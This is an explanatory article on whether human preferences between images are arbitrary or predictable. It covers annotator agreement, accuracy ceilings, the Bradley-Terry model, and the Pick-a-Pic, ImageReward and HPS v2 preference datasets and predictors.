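# Can human visual preferences be modelled, or are they arbitrary?

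## What it would mean for visual preferences to be arbitrary

A visual preference is a person's liking for one image over another. Psychologists measure these preferences by asking people to rate or compare pictures. More recently, machine-learning researchers have collected large numbers of them from users of text-to-image generators, programs that turn a written description (a prompt) into a picture. The researchers have trained other programs on these records to predict which picture a person will like, and the predictions are better than guesses, though far from perfect. Preferences could be arbitrary in several senses, and successful prediction is much stronger evidence against some of them than against others.

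Take two images that a generator produced from the prompt "Snow covered mountain range with wooden dock". Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, use this pair to illustrate how two users can reach opposite verdicts. Each user looks at several aspects of the images, the two users give those aspects different priority, and so one prefers the image that the other rejects. The same thing happens in the choices that Lee and colleagues recorded. They asked 75 people to rank sets of four images, each set generated from a single prompt, and some people put different images first in the same set. (They had thrown out beforehand the sets that seemed unlikely to divide people, so their records show that such disagreement occurs and not how common it is.)

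By itself, the disagreement over the wooden dock shows only that two people differed once. Someone who infers from it that preferences are arbitrary could mean any of four things:

1. Preferences are unrepeatable: the same person chooses differently next time.
2. Preferences are unshared: people differ from each other.
3. Preferences are unrelated to the image: nothing in either picture accounts for the choice.
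4. Preferences are groundless: they may be perfectly predictable, but they rest on habit or convention and not on reasons.

If people chose by tossing a coin, their preferences would be unrepeatable, unshared and unrelated to the image. Otherwise, preferences can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a person could give the same verdict on an image of a dock every year for life and find nobody who agreed.

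### What would count as evidence

Repeatability can be tested by showing people the same images again after they have had time to forget their answers, but it is quicker to look for contradictions within one sitting. In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, Kattner and Gast (2022) had 145 people compare every pair from 20 abstract paintings, or 190 choices each. Someone who prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A has chosen in a circle, and no fixed ranking fits all three choices. Random choices would produce an average of 285 such circles among the 1,140 possible trios of paintings. The participants averaged 39. Kattner and Gast excluded one person whose 279 circles were indistinguishable from chance, but nearly everyone else's choices were far from random.

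The participants also rated each painting before and after the comparisons, and the paintings' average ratings in the two rounds correlated at 0.92. This is limited evidence of repeatability, because opposite changes in individual people's ratings cancel out in an average, and the rounds were close together, as the whole task took about twelve minutes.

Researchers test whether preferences are shared by showing several people the same pairs of images and counting how often two people prefer the same image. Two people would agree 50% of the time if their preferences had nothing in common. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared the same 400 pairs, and when two of them both picked an image, they picked the same one 83.8% of the time. They judged each pair with its prompt in mind, so some of that agreement may be about which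 image followed the prompt better rather than which looked better.

Two people with the same tastes can still disagree if their choices are inconsistent. Suppose both prefer image A, but each picks it only 80% of the time. They will agree on only 68% of occasions (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). For this reason *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of the aesthetic effects of artworks, had participants rate each work twice, which let the researchers compare people's agreement with others to the consistency of their own ratings.

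Differences between people's preferences are also not entirely random. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, examined three datasets of rated photographs and paintings. The expected agreement between two people's ratings was only 0.19 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect. Yet a rater's average departure from the crowd on some images accounted for 18% to 31% of the variation in that rater's departures on others. This is limited evidence of stable personal taste, since a person who marks everything harshly would produce the same pattern, but it does show that part of what looks like noise comes from consistent differences between raters.

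The same datasets are strong evidence against the idea that preferences are unrelated to the image. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad estimated the agreement between the average ratings of two separate groups at 0.84 to 0.96. Within each group, only the picture changes from one average to the next, so something in the pictures must be affecting the averages. Also, if a program given only the image and the prompt can predict people's choices between images that weren't in its training data, then those choices depend on something in the image or in its fit to the prompt.

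Choices that followed a picture's position on the screen, or the order in which pictures appeared, would be evidence that preferences are arbitrary. Kattner and Gast randomised both. A program's failure to predict choices is weak evidence, because the program may be measuring the wrong properties. For example, someone may prefer one picture of a dock because it resembles a dock from a childhood holiday. That preference depends on the image, but a program with no information about the person could not detect it.

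A preference can pass every test so far and still be groundless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) gives the example of driving on the right in the United States. All drivers there do it every day, and anyone can predict that they will do it tomorrow. But driving on the left would have served equally well, and nothing about roads themselves favours either side.

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes a similar effect within one person. In its experiments, people put values on familiar products and simple experiences. An irrelevant number, sometimes taken from the person's own social security number, strongly influenced the first valuation. Later valuations then moved sensibly with differences in quality or quantity, which gave the whole pattern an "illusion of order". The experiments didn't involve images, but they show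 that orderly, predictable judgments can have an accidental starting point. Philosophers of taste have long disagreed about whether an accidental origin deprives a preference of reasons and whether liking a picture calls for reasons at all, and these questions need argument as well as data.

Some visual preferences are arbitrary in a limited and uncontroversial sense. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's distinction between choosing, which people do for reasons, and picking, which they do when they are indifferent. A person who likes two images equally and has to click on one of them is picking. That click is a poor record of the person's taste, but it is no evidence about their clearer preferences. How often people pick depends a good deal on how researchers put the question.

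### How researchers record preferences

The simplest record of a preference is a rating. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, showed people one image at a time and had them move a slider along a scale marked bad, poor, fair, good and excellent. A rating shows how much someone likes an image, but people use scales differently, so a harsh rater's "fair" may express the same liking as a generous rater's "good".

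A pairwise choice avoids that problem but doesn't record how strong the preference is. To collect the Pick-a-Pic dataset, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which users typed their own prompts, saw two images and either clicked on the better one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. In pilot tests, they had also tried showing two or four images without the tie option, but two images with ties kept users more engaged and produced more agreement between them.

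Rankings are a third format. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators (people who record judgments for a dataset) rank four to nine images for each prompt by preference, then split each ranking into pairs. Four images yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so each ranking supplies many comparisons. But pairs from a single ranking can never be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, so this format can't reveal the inconsistencies that Kattner and Gast counted.

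Measured agreement depends on how ties are treated. The 83.8% agreement between annotators in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* excludes every pair that either annotator called a tie. With ties included as a third possible answer, their agreement was 0.49 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How a preference predictor works

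A preference predictor is a program that scores an image, often together with its prompt. The score is meant to rise with how much people like the image. Machine-learning papers usually call such a program a reward model. PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on their dataset, is a fairly simple example. One neural network converts the prompt into a list of numbers, and another converts the image into a list of the same length. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and rescales the total to get the score.

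Training requires some rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly always this is the Bradley-Terry model, which, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. If image A has the score sA and image B the score sB, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

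Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap affects the prediction, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

For each recorded pair, the training procedure uses the current scores to calculate the probability of the person's actual choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 if the chosen image is one point ahead, 0.69 if the scores are level, and 1.31 if the chosen image is one point behind. The procedure then adjusts the networks slightly to reduce the penalty, which raises the chosen image's score relative to the other's. For a tie, Kirstain and colleagues set the target at 50% for each image, which draws the scores together. After training on hundreds of thousands of pairs, the networks can score images that nobody has judged.

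The formula doesn't show where a probability comes from. A figure of 73% could mean that 73% of people always choose A, or that everyone chooses A 73% of the time. Preferences are only partly shared in the first case and only partly repeatable in the second, but the scores are the same. For the wooden dock, where one user chose each image, the best fit from a single pair of scores gives each image a probability of 50%.

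Researchers can check whether people's choices fit the formula. The choices between paintings in Kattner and Gast's experiment fitted it well. The scores for the most and least liked paintings were about 2.8 apart, which implies that 94% of people would prefer the most liked one, and 137 of 144 people (95%) did. The paintings' average ratings also rose almost in a straight line with these scores, so choices and ratings gave much the same information about the group as a whole. In a second experiment, with photographs of 20 faces, the pooled choices did not fit the formula, but the choices did fit once Kattner and Gast estimated the faces' scores separately for male and female participants.

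The formula cannot represent some patterns of preference. Suppose one person ranks three images A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but by two votes to one the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) traces to the Marquis de Condorcet's work of 1784. No single score per image can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If the scores matched the two-to-one votes for A over B and for B over C, the formula would give an 80% chance of preferring A to C, but only one of the three people does.

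*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that every longer circle contains a circle of three, so checking trios is enough. Circles seem to be rare in practice. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) cites analyses that found relatively few of them. When Kattner and Gast pooled their participants' choices between paintings, the majority preferences formed a circle in only two of the 1,140 trios. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a predictor that can represent circles, but the usual approach is still to give each option a single score.

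### How researchers measure success

When the records are ratings, researchers often report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely predicted and actual values follow a straight line. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree and ignores the distances between items. Xu and colleagues had people rank six image generators and compared the result with the ranking from CLIP, an older measure of how well an image matches its prompt. The generator that came first in CLIP's ranking came fourth in the people's, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.60.

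Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the predictor gives the higher score to the image the person preferred. Blind guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, called the chance level, when every pair has a winner. Ties can raise the chance level. Kirstain and colleagues gave a predictor half a point whenever either the person or the predictor, but not both, declared a tie. Under that rule, a program that called every pair a tie would get half a point for each pair with a winner and a full point for each real tie, so it would beat 50% on any test set with ties. They put the chance level for their test at 56.8%.

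A predictor's accuracy also depends on how many of the test pairs a person rated nearly alike. People rating images with a slider hardly ever give two of them exactly the same score, so even a trivial difference counts as a preference. When Maerten and colleagues left out the nearly tied pairs, the accuracy of their unchanged predictor rose from about two thirds to nearly 80%.

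## How disagreement limits any prediction

A program that predicts preferences without any information about the person choosing must give the same answer for everyone. When people disagree about a pair of images, that answer will be wrong for some of them, which puts a ceiling on the program's accuracy. Researchers can estimate this ceiling from how often people agree with each other, and it is usually higher than the agreement rate.

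### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose 80% of people prefer the left of two images and 20% prefer the right. Two random people will agree 68% of the time, because both prefer the left image 64% of the time and both prefer the right one 4% of the time. A program that always picks the left image will match a random person 80% of the time. Two people would also agree 68% of the time if they had the same favourite but each picked it only 80% of the time.

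The program beats person-to-person agreement without any superhuman insight into pictures. It only has to name the more popular image. Another person is a worse guide, because that person belongs to the minority a fifth of the time. In general, if a share p of people prefers the more popular image,

chance that two people agree = p² + (1 − p)²

best possible accuracy = p

The best accuracy is higher than the agreement rate unless people are unanimous or evenly split.

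In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022), Richie, Grover and Tsui used simulations to show that a program can agree with an annotator more than two annotators agree with each other, contrary to a common belief. They noted that many real systems had already done so. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) repeats one of their examples, in which programs scored 67% and people 57% on F1, a common measure of accuracy.

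A test set contains many pairs, and people may split differently on each. If A is the average agreement rate and nobody can declare a tie, the ceiling lies between

A and ½(1 + √(2A − 1))

The highest accuracy a program can reach equals the agreement rate, A, if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, because the best accuracy on each kind of pair equals its agreement rate. The limit is highest if people split in the same proportion on every pair. It then equals the larger solution for p of A = p² + (1 − p)². For example, an agreement rate of 75% could come from a test set with half its pairs unanimous and half evenly split, where no program could beat 75%. It could also come from a test set where every pair splits about 85 to 15, where a program could reach about 85%.

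*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement rates of 78.1% and 65.3% for two datasets of choices between generated images. The best possible predictor would therefore match between 78.1% and 87.5% of individual choices in the first dataset, and between 65.3% and 77.7% in the second. Matching 80% in the first dataset would be a good and plausible result, while matching 95% would mean the test was faulty.

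More detailed figures narrow the range for that dataset. Agreement ran from 61.6% to 93.1% depending on which two generators had made the images, so people don't split in the same proportion on every pair. Applying the formula to each combination of generators and averaging the results lowers the upper limit to about 86.7%. Wu and colleagues also measured how often one person's choices matched an averaged ranking, which comes close to measuring the ceiling directly. They found 85.0%, though this is slightly too high if each person's own ranking counted towards the average. Their corresponding figure for the other dataset, 53.9%, is well below the lower limit of 65.3%, so it can't be the same kind of measurement.

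A ceiling is an average over many pairs, so a program can score above or below it by luck on a small test. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* considers a test of 100 examples on which the best answer has a 60% chance of matching the recorded label. A program that always gives the best answer will score between 50% and 70% about 97% of the time, and almost never above 80%.

### One agreement rate, two explanations

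An agreement rate, like a Bradley-Terry probability, doesn't show whether people differ from each other or each person's own answers vary. If 70% of answers about a pair favour the left image, two people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) in either case, but the limits on prediction are very different.

| | Each person always chooses the same way | Everyone wavers with 70/30 odds |
|---|---|---|
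| Two people agree | 58% | 58% |
| A person agrees with their own earlier choice | 100% | 58% |
| Best accuracy with no information about the person | 70% | 70% |
| Best accuracy of a personalised predictor | 100% | 70% |

Suppose people disagree about which of two images they prefer. If each person always makes the same choice, a program with enough information about them could predict every choice. If instead everyone wavers between the images with the same odds, they share the same taste, and a personalised predictor can do no better than one that always names the left image.

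People's choices may diverge because of noise or because of different aesthetic standards, and only repeated judgements can separate the two. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases it is hard to tell which explains the divergent choices in their dataset. They also didn't track which annotator made which choice, so nobody can check the records for stable differences between people.

The formula for the ceiling also works for a single person if we replace how often people agree with each other with how often that person repeats their own earlier choices. If someone repeats 80% of their choices, even a predictor with perfect information about their taste has a ceiling between 80% and 89%.

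Real people seem to fall between the two extremes. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts on Chinese painting compare pairs of paintings, and showed each expert 30 of the pairs twice. The experts repeated between 78.3% and 93.3% of their answers. These figures may slightly overstate the experts' consistency, because as few as ten other pairs separated the two showings and some experts may have remembered their first answers.

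Annotators can waver for more than one reason. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) presents a statistical model in which a recorded answer depends on the annotator's own interpretation of the item, any ambiguity that makes the item hard for everyone, the annotator's stable habits, and momentary noise. A group of annotators could all waver because two images are almost equally appealing or because they are tired, and using better-rested annotators would reduce only the wavering caused by tiredness.

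### How averaging hides disagreement

Averages can look very reliable even when individuals have little in common. To see why, suppose each rating is the sum of a part that all raters share and a part peculiar to the rater, which includes both personal taste and noise. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, the shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance in one person's ratings, and the peculiar part accounts for 1 − r. Averaging over k people leaves the shared part as it was but divides the variance of the peculiar part by k. The shared part's fraction of the variance in the average is therefore

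r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. It gives the reliability of the average, which is the expected correlation between that average and the average from another group of the same size.

When r is 0.20, the reliability of the average rating is 0.56 for five raters, 0.71 for ten and 0.92 for 48. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) reports similar values. When groups of about 48 people rated abstract artworks, two people's ratings correlated at only about 0.20, but the reliability of the average was 0.92. Leder and colleagues warn that the reliability of the average may strongly overstate how much people agree. The formula also explains how Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad could find strong agreement between the averages of two groups but little between two individuals.

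A program that predicts average ratings well may therefore predict individual ratings poorly. If the correlation between two people's ratings, r, is 0.20, a program that captured the shared part perfectly would correlate almost perfectly with the average of a large group. Its correlation with one person's ratings would be 0.45, the square root of 0.20. As with pairwise choices, the program would still predict a person's ratings better than another person's ratings would.

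Majority votes have the same effect. If people split 70/30 over a pair, the majority of five random voters will favour the more popular image 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 voters will favour it 98% of the time. Larger groups make the consensus label more dependable, but 30% of people still prefer the other image. A program that always picks the more popular image will therefore score close to 100% against the consensus labels of large groups and 70% against individual choices.

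*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this effect on texts labelled by both people and language models. The models generally agreed more with the human majority than with individual people. Comparing the same model answers with the majority instead of with individuals raised agreement by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. According to the study, higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because a majority can override a defensible minority reading.

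When a question has a correct answer, a program can agree with the majority and still be wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes agreement with annotators from accuracy against an unobserved true label, and notes that the two have been confused in many benchmarks. It isn't obvious that preferences have a true label beyond what people like, and a record of choices doesn't show that the minority is mistaken.

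### How the question changes the agreement

People will agree more often by luck when they have fewer answers to choose from. Kappa corrects for this. If Po is the observed agreement rate and Pe is the rate to expect by chance, then

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

When people choose between two answers equally often, Pe is 50% and kappa is 2A − 1. An agreement rate of 78.1% then gives a kappa of 0.56.

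Kappa can be hard to interpret. In the 400 comparisons in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, with ties as a third answer, the annotators agreed 75.6% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.49. About 67% of the answers favoured one version of the image generator, 26% favoured the other, and 7% were ties. Kappa was lower than the raw agreement because it measures only agreement beyond chance, and two people who answered at random in those proportions would agree 52% of the time (0.67² + 0.26² + 0.07²).

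But the annotators may have favoured one generator because its images were better, in which case some of this "chance" agreement is shared taste. If the researchers had labelled the two images in each pair at random instead of by generator, the same answers would have given a chance rate of about 44% and a kappa of about 0.56. People also differ in how readily they declare a tie. The reported counts imply that one annotator called 48 of the 400 pairs ties and another only seven.

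Researchers often judge a kappa by conventional bands. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", and says researchers typically look for more than 0.67 in annotation studies. These thresholds make sense for checking whether annotators have understood a question with a right answer. On a question of taste, a kappa of 0.49 may accurately reflect differences in what people like.

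The choice between ratings and comparisons matters too. Zhao and colleagues had the same experts use both methods to judge 150 paintings, 50 in each of three categories. Five experts per category scored each painting from 1 to 5 on overall quality and four more specific aspects, such as composition. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the paintings on the same aspects and could declare ties. The researchers then used each expert's scores to infer which painting in each pair the expert thought was better, to compare the two methods on the same pairs.

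| | Direct comparisons | Choices implied by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All five experts agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| At least four experts agree | 65.6% | 52.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.373 | 0.306 |

The experts disagreed partly because they used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of paintings they scored either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. A five-point scale also forces experts to give many paintings the same score, even when they slightly prefer one to another.

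The experts' overall rankings also agreed more when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items identically, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. This test is less fair than the one in the table, because each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per aspect but received only one score from each expert. Momentary changes in an expert's judgment were therefore more likely to cancel out in the comparisons. The experts also always rated the paintings first, so they knew them better by the time they compared them. Zhao and colleagues accept that they can't rule out an effect of familiarity.

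Instructions can also produce agreement. Wu and colleagues invited annotators to use their personal taste but also told them to rank an attractive image above a badly distorted one, even if the distorted one fitted the prompt better. When two images were about equally appealing, annotators had to favour the one that fitted the prompt. Some of the 78.1% agreement may therefore come from these instructions.

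### Is disagreement noise or information?

Researchers who collect several answers to the same question usually take the majority or the average and discard the rest. Sometimes they have good reason to. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes disagreement caused by lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and simple mistakes, among other things, as noise. If such errors are independent, averaging reduces them at the rate the Spearman-Brown formula gives. Averaging also makes sense when a developer has to choose one image for everybody, since the most popular image will please the most people, whatever the reason others disagree.

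*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) disputes the assumption that every example has one correct answer. Aroyo and Welty asked people to read medical sentences and mark the relation between two highlighted terms. Everyone agreed that one sentence described antibiotics as a treatment for typhus. They disagreed about another, which said that people had used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. That sentence only hints that antibiotics treat the disease, so the disagreement reflected real ambiguity. Aroyo and Welty proposed keeping the whole distribution of answers, which they called "crowd truth", and found that it stabilised with about 15 to 20 people per sentence. They also found that more detailed guidelines reduced disagreement without improving the data, because they pushed people into choices they might not believe in.

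Crowd truth still needs a way to catch careless workers. Aroyo and Welty set aside the least clear sentences, then label workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else. This is reasonable for medical sentences, but with pictures it would exclude people with stable but unusual tastes, because their answers look just like a careless worker's until someone asks them the same questions again.

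Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the term "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that conflicting answers can't all be right. She accepts majority voting for questions like whether an image contains a bird, and treats slips of attention as errors. But she argues that many questions have several plausible answers, and that researchers should release each annotator's labels and test programs against the spread of answers as well as the majority.

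The choice of test can greatly change how two programs compare. Suppose people split 70/30 over a pair of images, and one program gives the more popular image a 70% chance while another gives it 99%. Both rank the same image first, so their accuracy is identical. But under the logarithmic penalty that researchers use to train predictors, the first program has an average penalty of 0.61, and the second, which is overconfident, has 1.39.

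Later work mostly supports treating at least some disagreement as information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from seven major venues and call treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap". *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites evidence that keeping disagreement in the data can improve a program's performance and bring out minority views. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) is more cautious and avoids classifying variation as noise or signal in advance.

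Averaging visual preferences calls for caution, because a single round of choices between two images mixes people's inconsistency from one round to the next with stable differences in taste between them. Averaging removes the inconsistency, which no predictor could have anticipated, but it also removes the differences in taste that a personalised predictor would need.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to separate annotators' stable opinions from noise by estimating how consistent annotators were with themselves. They then compared programs' predictions with each annotator's stable opinion. On one task, detecting toxic online comments, this lowered the score from 0.95 under the usual method to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

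## The first large datasets of choices between generated images

In 2023, three research projects, Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Human Preference Dataset v2, each collected more than 100,000 choices between generated images and trained a preference predictor on them. The claim that programs can learn which generated images people like comes largely from these projects. All three predictors did clearly better than chance on new images. But their headline scores of 70.5%, 65.1% and 83.3% aren't directly comparable, because the researchers asked different kinds of people different questions and measured success in different ways.

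### Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain and colleagues wanted choices from people who cared about the result, so they advertised their web application on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit and did not pay users. People came to make pictures from their own prompts, such as "A panda bear as a mad scientist", and judged the results. The images came from several versions of the generator Stable Diffusion, with varied settings. The researchers banned people who judged unreasonably fast and at first limited each user to 1,000 interactions. The dataset version they used for training contained 583,747 choices by 4,375 people on 37,523 prompts.

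The researchers kept 500 prompts for the final test, each from a different user, with one pair of images per prompt. None of these prompts appeared in the training data, but the users who wrote them could have, because the researchers split the data by prompt and not by user. The test therefore shows how well the predictor handles new prompts, but is less informative about new users.

PickScore began as CLIP-H, a large version of the CLIP network, which could already match images to captions but had not been trained on preferences. Kirstain and colleagues trained it for 4,000 steps of 128 pairs each, which took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. They gave less weight to pairs from heavily used prompts so that a few prompts would not dominate. The network's test score rose from 60.8% to 70.5%. Only the training had changed, so the gain of nearly ten points must come from regularities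 in the users' choices. When PickScore and CLIP-H ranked a pair differently, PickScore often gave the higher score to the more attractive image, sometimes even though it matched the prompt less well.

The score of 70.5% is not quite the share of pairs that PickScore got right, because of the half points for ties. Picking winners at random earns 50% on average. If t is the share of real ties, the strategy of calling every pair a tie earns

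t + (1 − t)/2 = 50% + t/2

Always predicting a tie would score exactly 56.8%, the reported chance level, if 68 of the 500 pairs were ties. A predictor from the research group LAION, which scores the look of an image without using its prompt, also got exactly 56.8%, probably for the same reason. Each predictor predicted a tie when its probabilities for the two images differed by less than a threshold, which Kirstain and colleagues chose because it worked best on a separate set of pairs. If a predictor has almost no useful information, the best threshold makes it predict a tie for every pair.

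A model that never predicts ties would have to pick the preferred image in about 74% of the pairs without a tie to score 70.5%. PickScore's lead of 13.7 points over chance is far too large to be luck.

### Was PickScore superhuman?

Kirstain and colleagues called PickScore's performance "superhuman" because "human experts" scored only 68.0% on the same test, but that comparison supports a much weaker claim. They repeated the word in an announcement on the website of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. (The announcement gives PickScore's accuracy as 70.2%, which differs from the paper's figure by one or two test pairs.)

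The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they were guessing what a stranger had wanted. Someone who typed "Portrait of a giant, fluffy, ninja teddy bear" may have had a cartoon or a photograph in mind, and would have judged the two images accordingly. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that "superhuman" here means better than an annotator who doesn't know the user's context, idea or motivation.

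Neither PickScore nor the experts had access to the user's intentions, but PickScore had more than half a million earlier choices by the same population of users, while the experts had only their own taste and what they could infer from the prompt. In any case, a program that names the more popular image should predict a user's choice better than another person would, because the best possible accuracy is nearly always higher than the rate at which two people agree.

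The scoring rule may also have helped PickScore. Suppose the user has a 45% chance of preferring the left image, a 38% chance of preferring the right one and a 17% chance of calling a tie. Naming the left image scores 0.535 points on average, but declaring a tie scores 0.585. In general, declaring a tie scores higher on average whenever the gap between the two images' chances of being preferred is smaller than the chance that the user calls a tie. The predictors could benefit from this because their thresholds were tuned. The experts could also declare ties, but they had no such tuning, and a person who answers sincerely would follow this strategy only by accident.

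The test was also small. PickScore's lead of 2.5 points on 500 pairs amounts to about a dozen pairs. The sampling error of a score near 70% is about two points, so another 500 pairs could easily have put PickScore at 68% or the experts at 70%. Because both judged the same pairs, the error on the difference between their scores could be smaller than in two separate tests. How much smaller depends on how often they missed the same pairs.

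The paper gives PickScore's accuracy as 70.5 ± 0.142, a much smaller margin than this, because 0.142 is the variance across three training runs with different random seeds. It shows that retraining the network would give nearly the same score on these 500 pairs, but it doesn't measure how much the score would change on other pairs.

A safer reading is that PickScore predicted strangers' choices about as well as the researchers' friends did, and perhaps slightly better. That is still notable, because the program gives each image a single score and has no information about the user.

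PickScore's results are more impressive when choices are averaged. Kirstain and colleagues used 14,000 user choices on the test prompts to rate 45 combinations of generator and settings on the Elo scale, a chess rating system similar to the Bradley-Terry model. They calculated the ratings again from each predictor's choices. The correlation with the users' ratings was 0.79 for PickScore and 0.31 for CLIP-H. Individual quirks largely cancel out in these ratings, so a predictor that captures only shared taste can do well.

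They also compared PickScore with FID, a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. They had people rank images from nine combinations of generator and settings on 100 captions of everyday photographs. The combinations' win rates in these human rankings correlated at 0.917 with their win rates under PickScore and at −0.900 with those implied by FID, so people tended to prefer the images that were statistically less like photographs. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that this is due to a setting that makes images more vivid. Nine combinations are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but a strong negative correlation is hard to explain if people choose without regard to what is in the picture.

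### ImageReward

Xu and colleagues instead hired annotators through a professional company to judge images for other people's prompts, taken from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts by real users. In two months, the annotators produced valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairs.

Annotators first rated each image from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality. They then sorted the images for each prompt into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings. Written guidelines listed what to look for, such as one horn on a unicorn and two legs on Spider-Man. In most cases, annotators were to give fidelity and harmlessness more weight than a close match to the prompt.

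Many of these judgments have little to do with taste. Annotators found malformed or incoherent bodies in about 21% of the images, and a predictor can become much more accurate by learning to recognise errors such as a third arm. This is useful for building image generators, but a choice between a well-formed body and a malformed one is weaker evidence of aesthetic preference than a choice between two well-formed ones.

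Xu and colleagues accept that "a thousand readers have a thousand Hamlets", but they argue that judgments of generated images can reach a consensus, especially with objective criteria. They also selected for consensus. They tested applicants and rejected those who agreed too little with them and with the other annotators. Inspectors checked every annotation and passed invalid ones to someone else. The 466 prompts in the test set came from annotators who agreed more with the researchers than the rest did. These steps help to keep out careless work, but they would also keep out a careful person with unusual preferences.

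The predictor, also called ImageReward, started from BLIP, a network that processes an image and its prompt together. It quickly began to fit the peculiarities of the training pairs, so Xu and colleagues left 70% of its main layers unchanged. ImageReward matched the annotators' choices in 65.1% of the 6,399 test comparisons, compared with 57.8% for BLIP without the extra training and 54.8% for CLIP.

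Xu and colleagues also trained versions on fewer prompts.

| Training prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (BLIP's own matching score) | 57.8% |
| About 1,000 | 63.1% |
| About 2,000 | 63.2% |
| About 4,000 | 64.7% |
| About 8,000 | 65.1% |

More than two thirds of the total gain came from the first thousand prompts. We would expect this if annotators shared a few strong, easily learned preferences, such as a dislike of deformed bodies, and their other preferences were subtle or particular to individuals. Xu and colleagues are more optimistic and expect further gains from more data.

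To find out how often people agreed, the researchers used 778 pairs from 40 other prompts. Two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. The annotators' rate is almost exactly ImageReward's accuracy, but the predictor may still have had room to improve, because an agreement rate of 65.3% is compatible with a ceiling on accuracy as high as 77.7%. The two figures also come from different prompts, and the researchers had chosen the test set's annotators for their agreement, so those annotators may well have been more consistent than 65.3% implies.

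ImageReward therefore predicted an annotator's choices about as well as another annotator would, though how much better a model could do is unknown. Only one annotator ranked the images for each prompt, so the 65.1% accuracy measures agreement with individual annotators' choices, and the test data can't show which of those choices other people would have disputed.

### Human Preference Dataset v2

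Wu and colleagues built the largest of the three datasets. Their code repository, *HPS v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), lists about 798,000 choices between more than 430,000 images for 107,000 prompts. Some prompts came from DiffusionDB and others from captions of everyday photographs. Users of image generators often add strings of style words to their prompts. Contradictory style words make it hard to judge how well an image fits the prompt, so Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to clean up the prompts. The dataset includes real photographs and images from nine generators of several kinds, whereas earlier datasets relied mainly on Stable Diffusion and related models.

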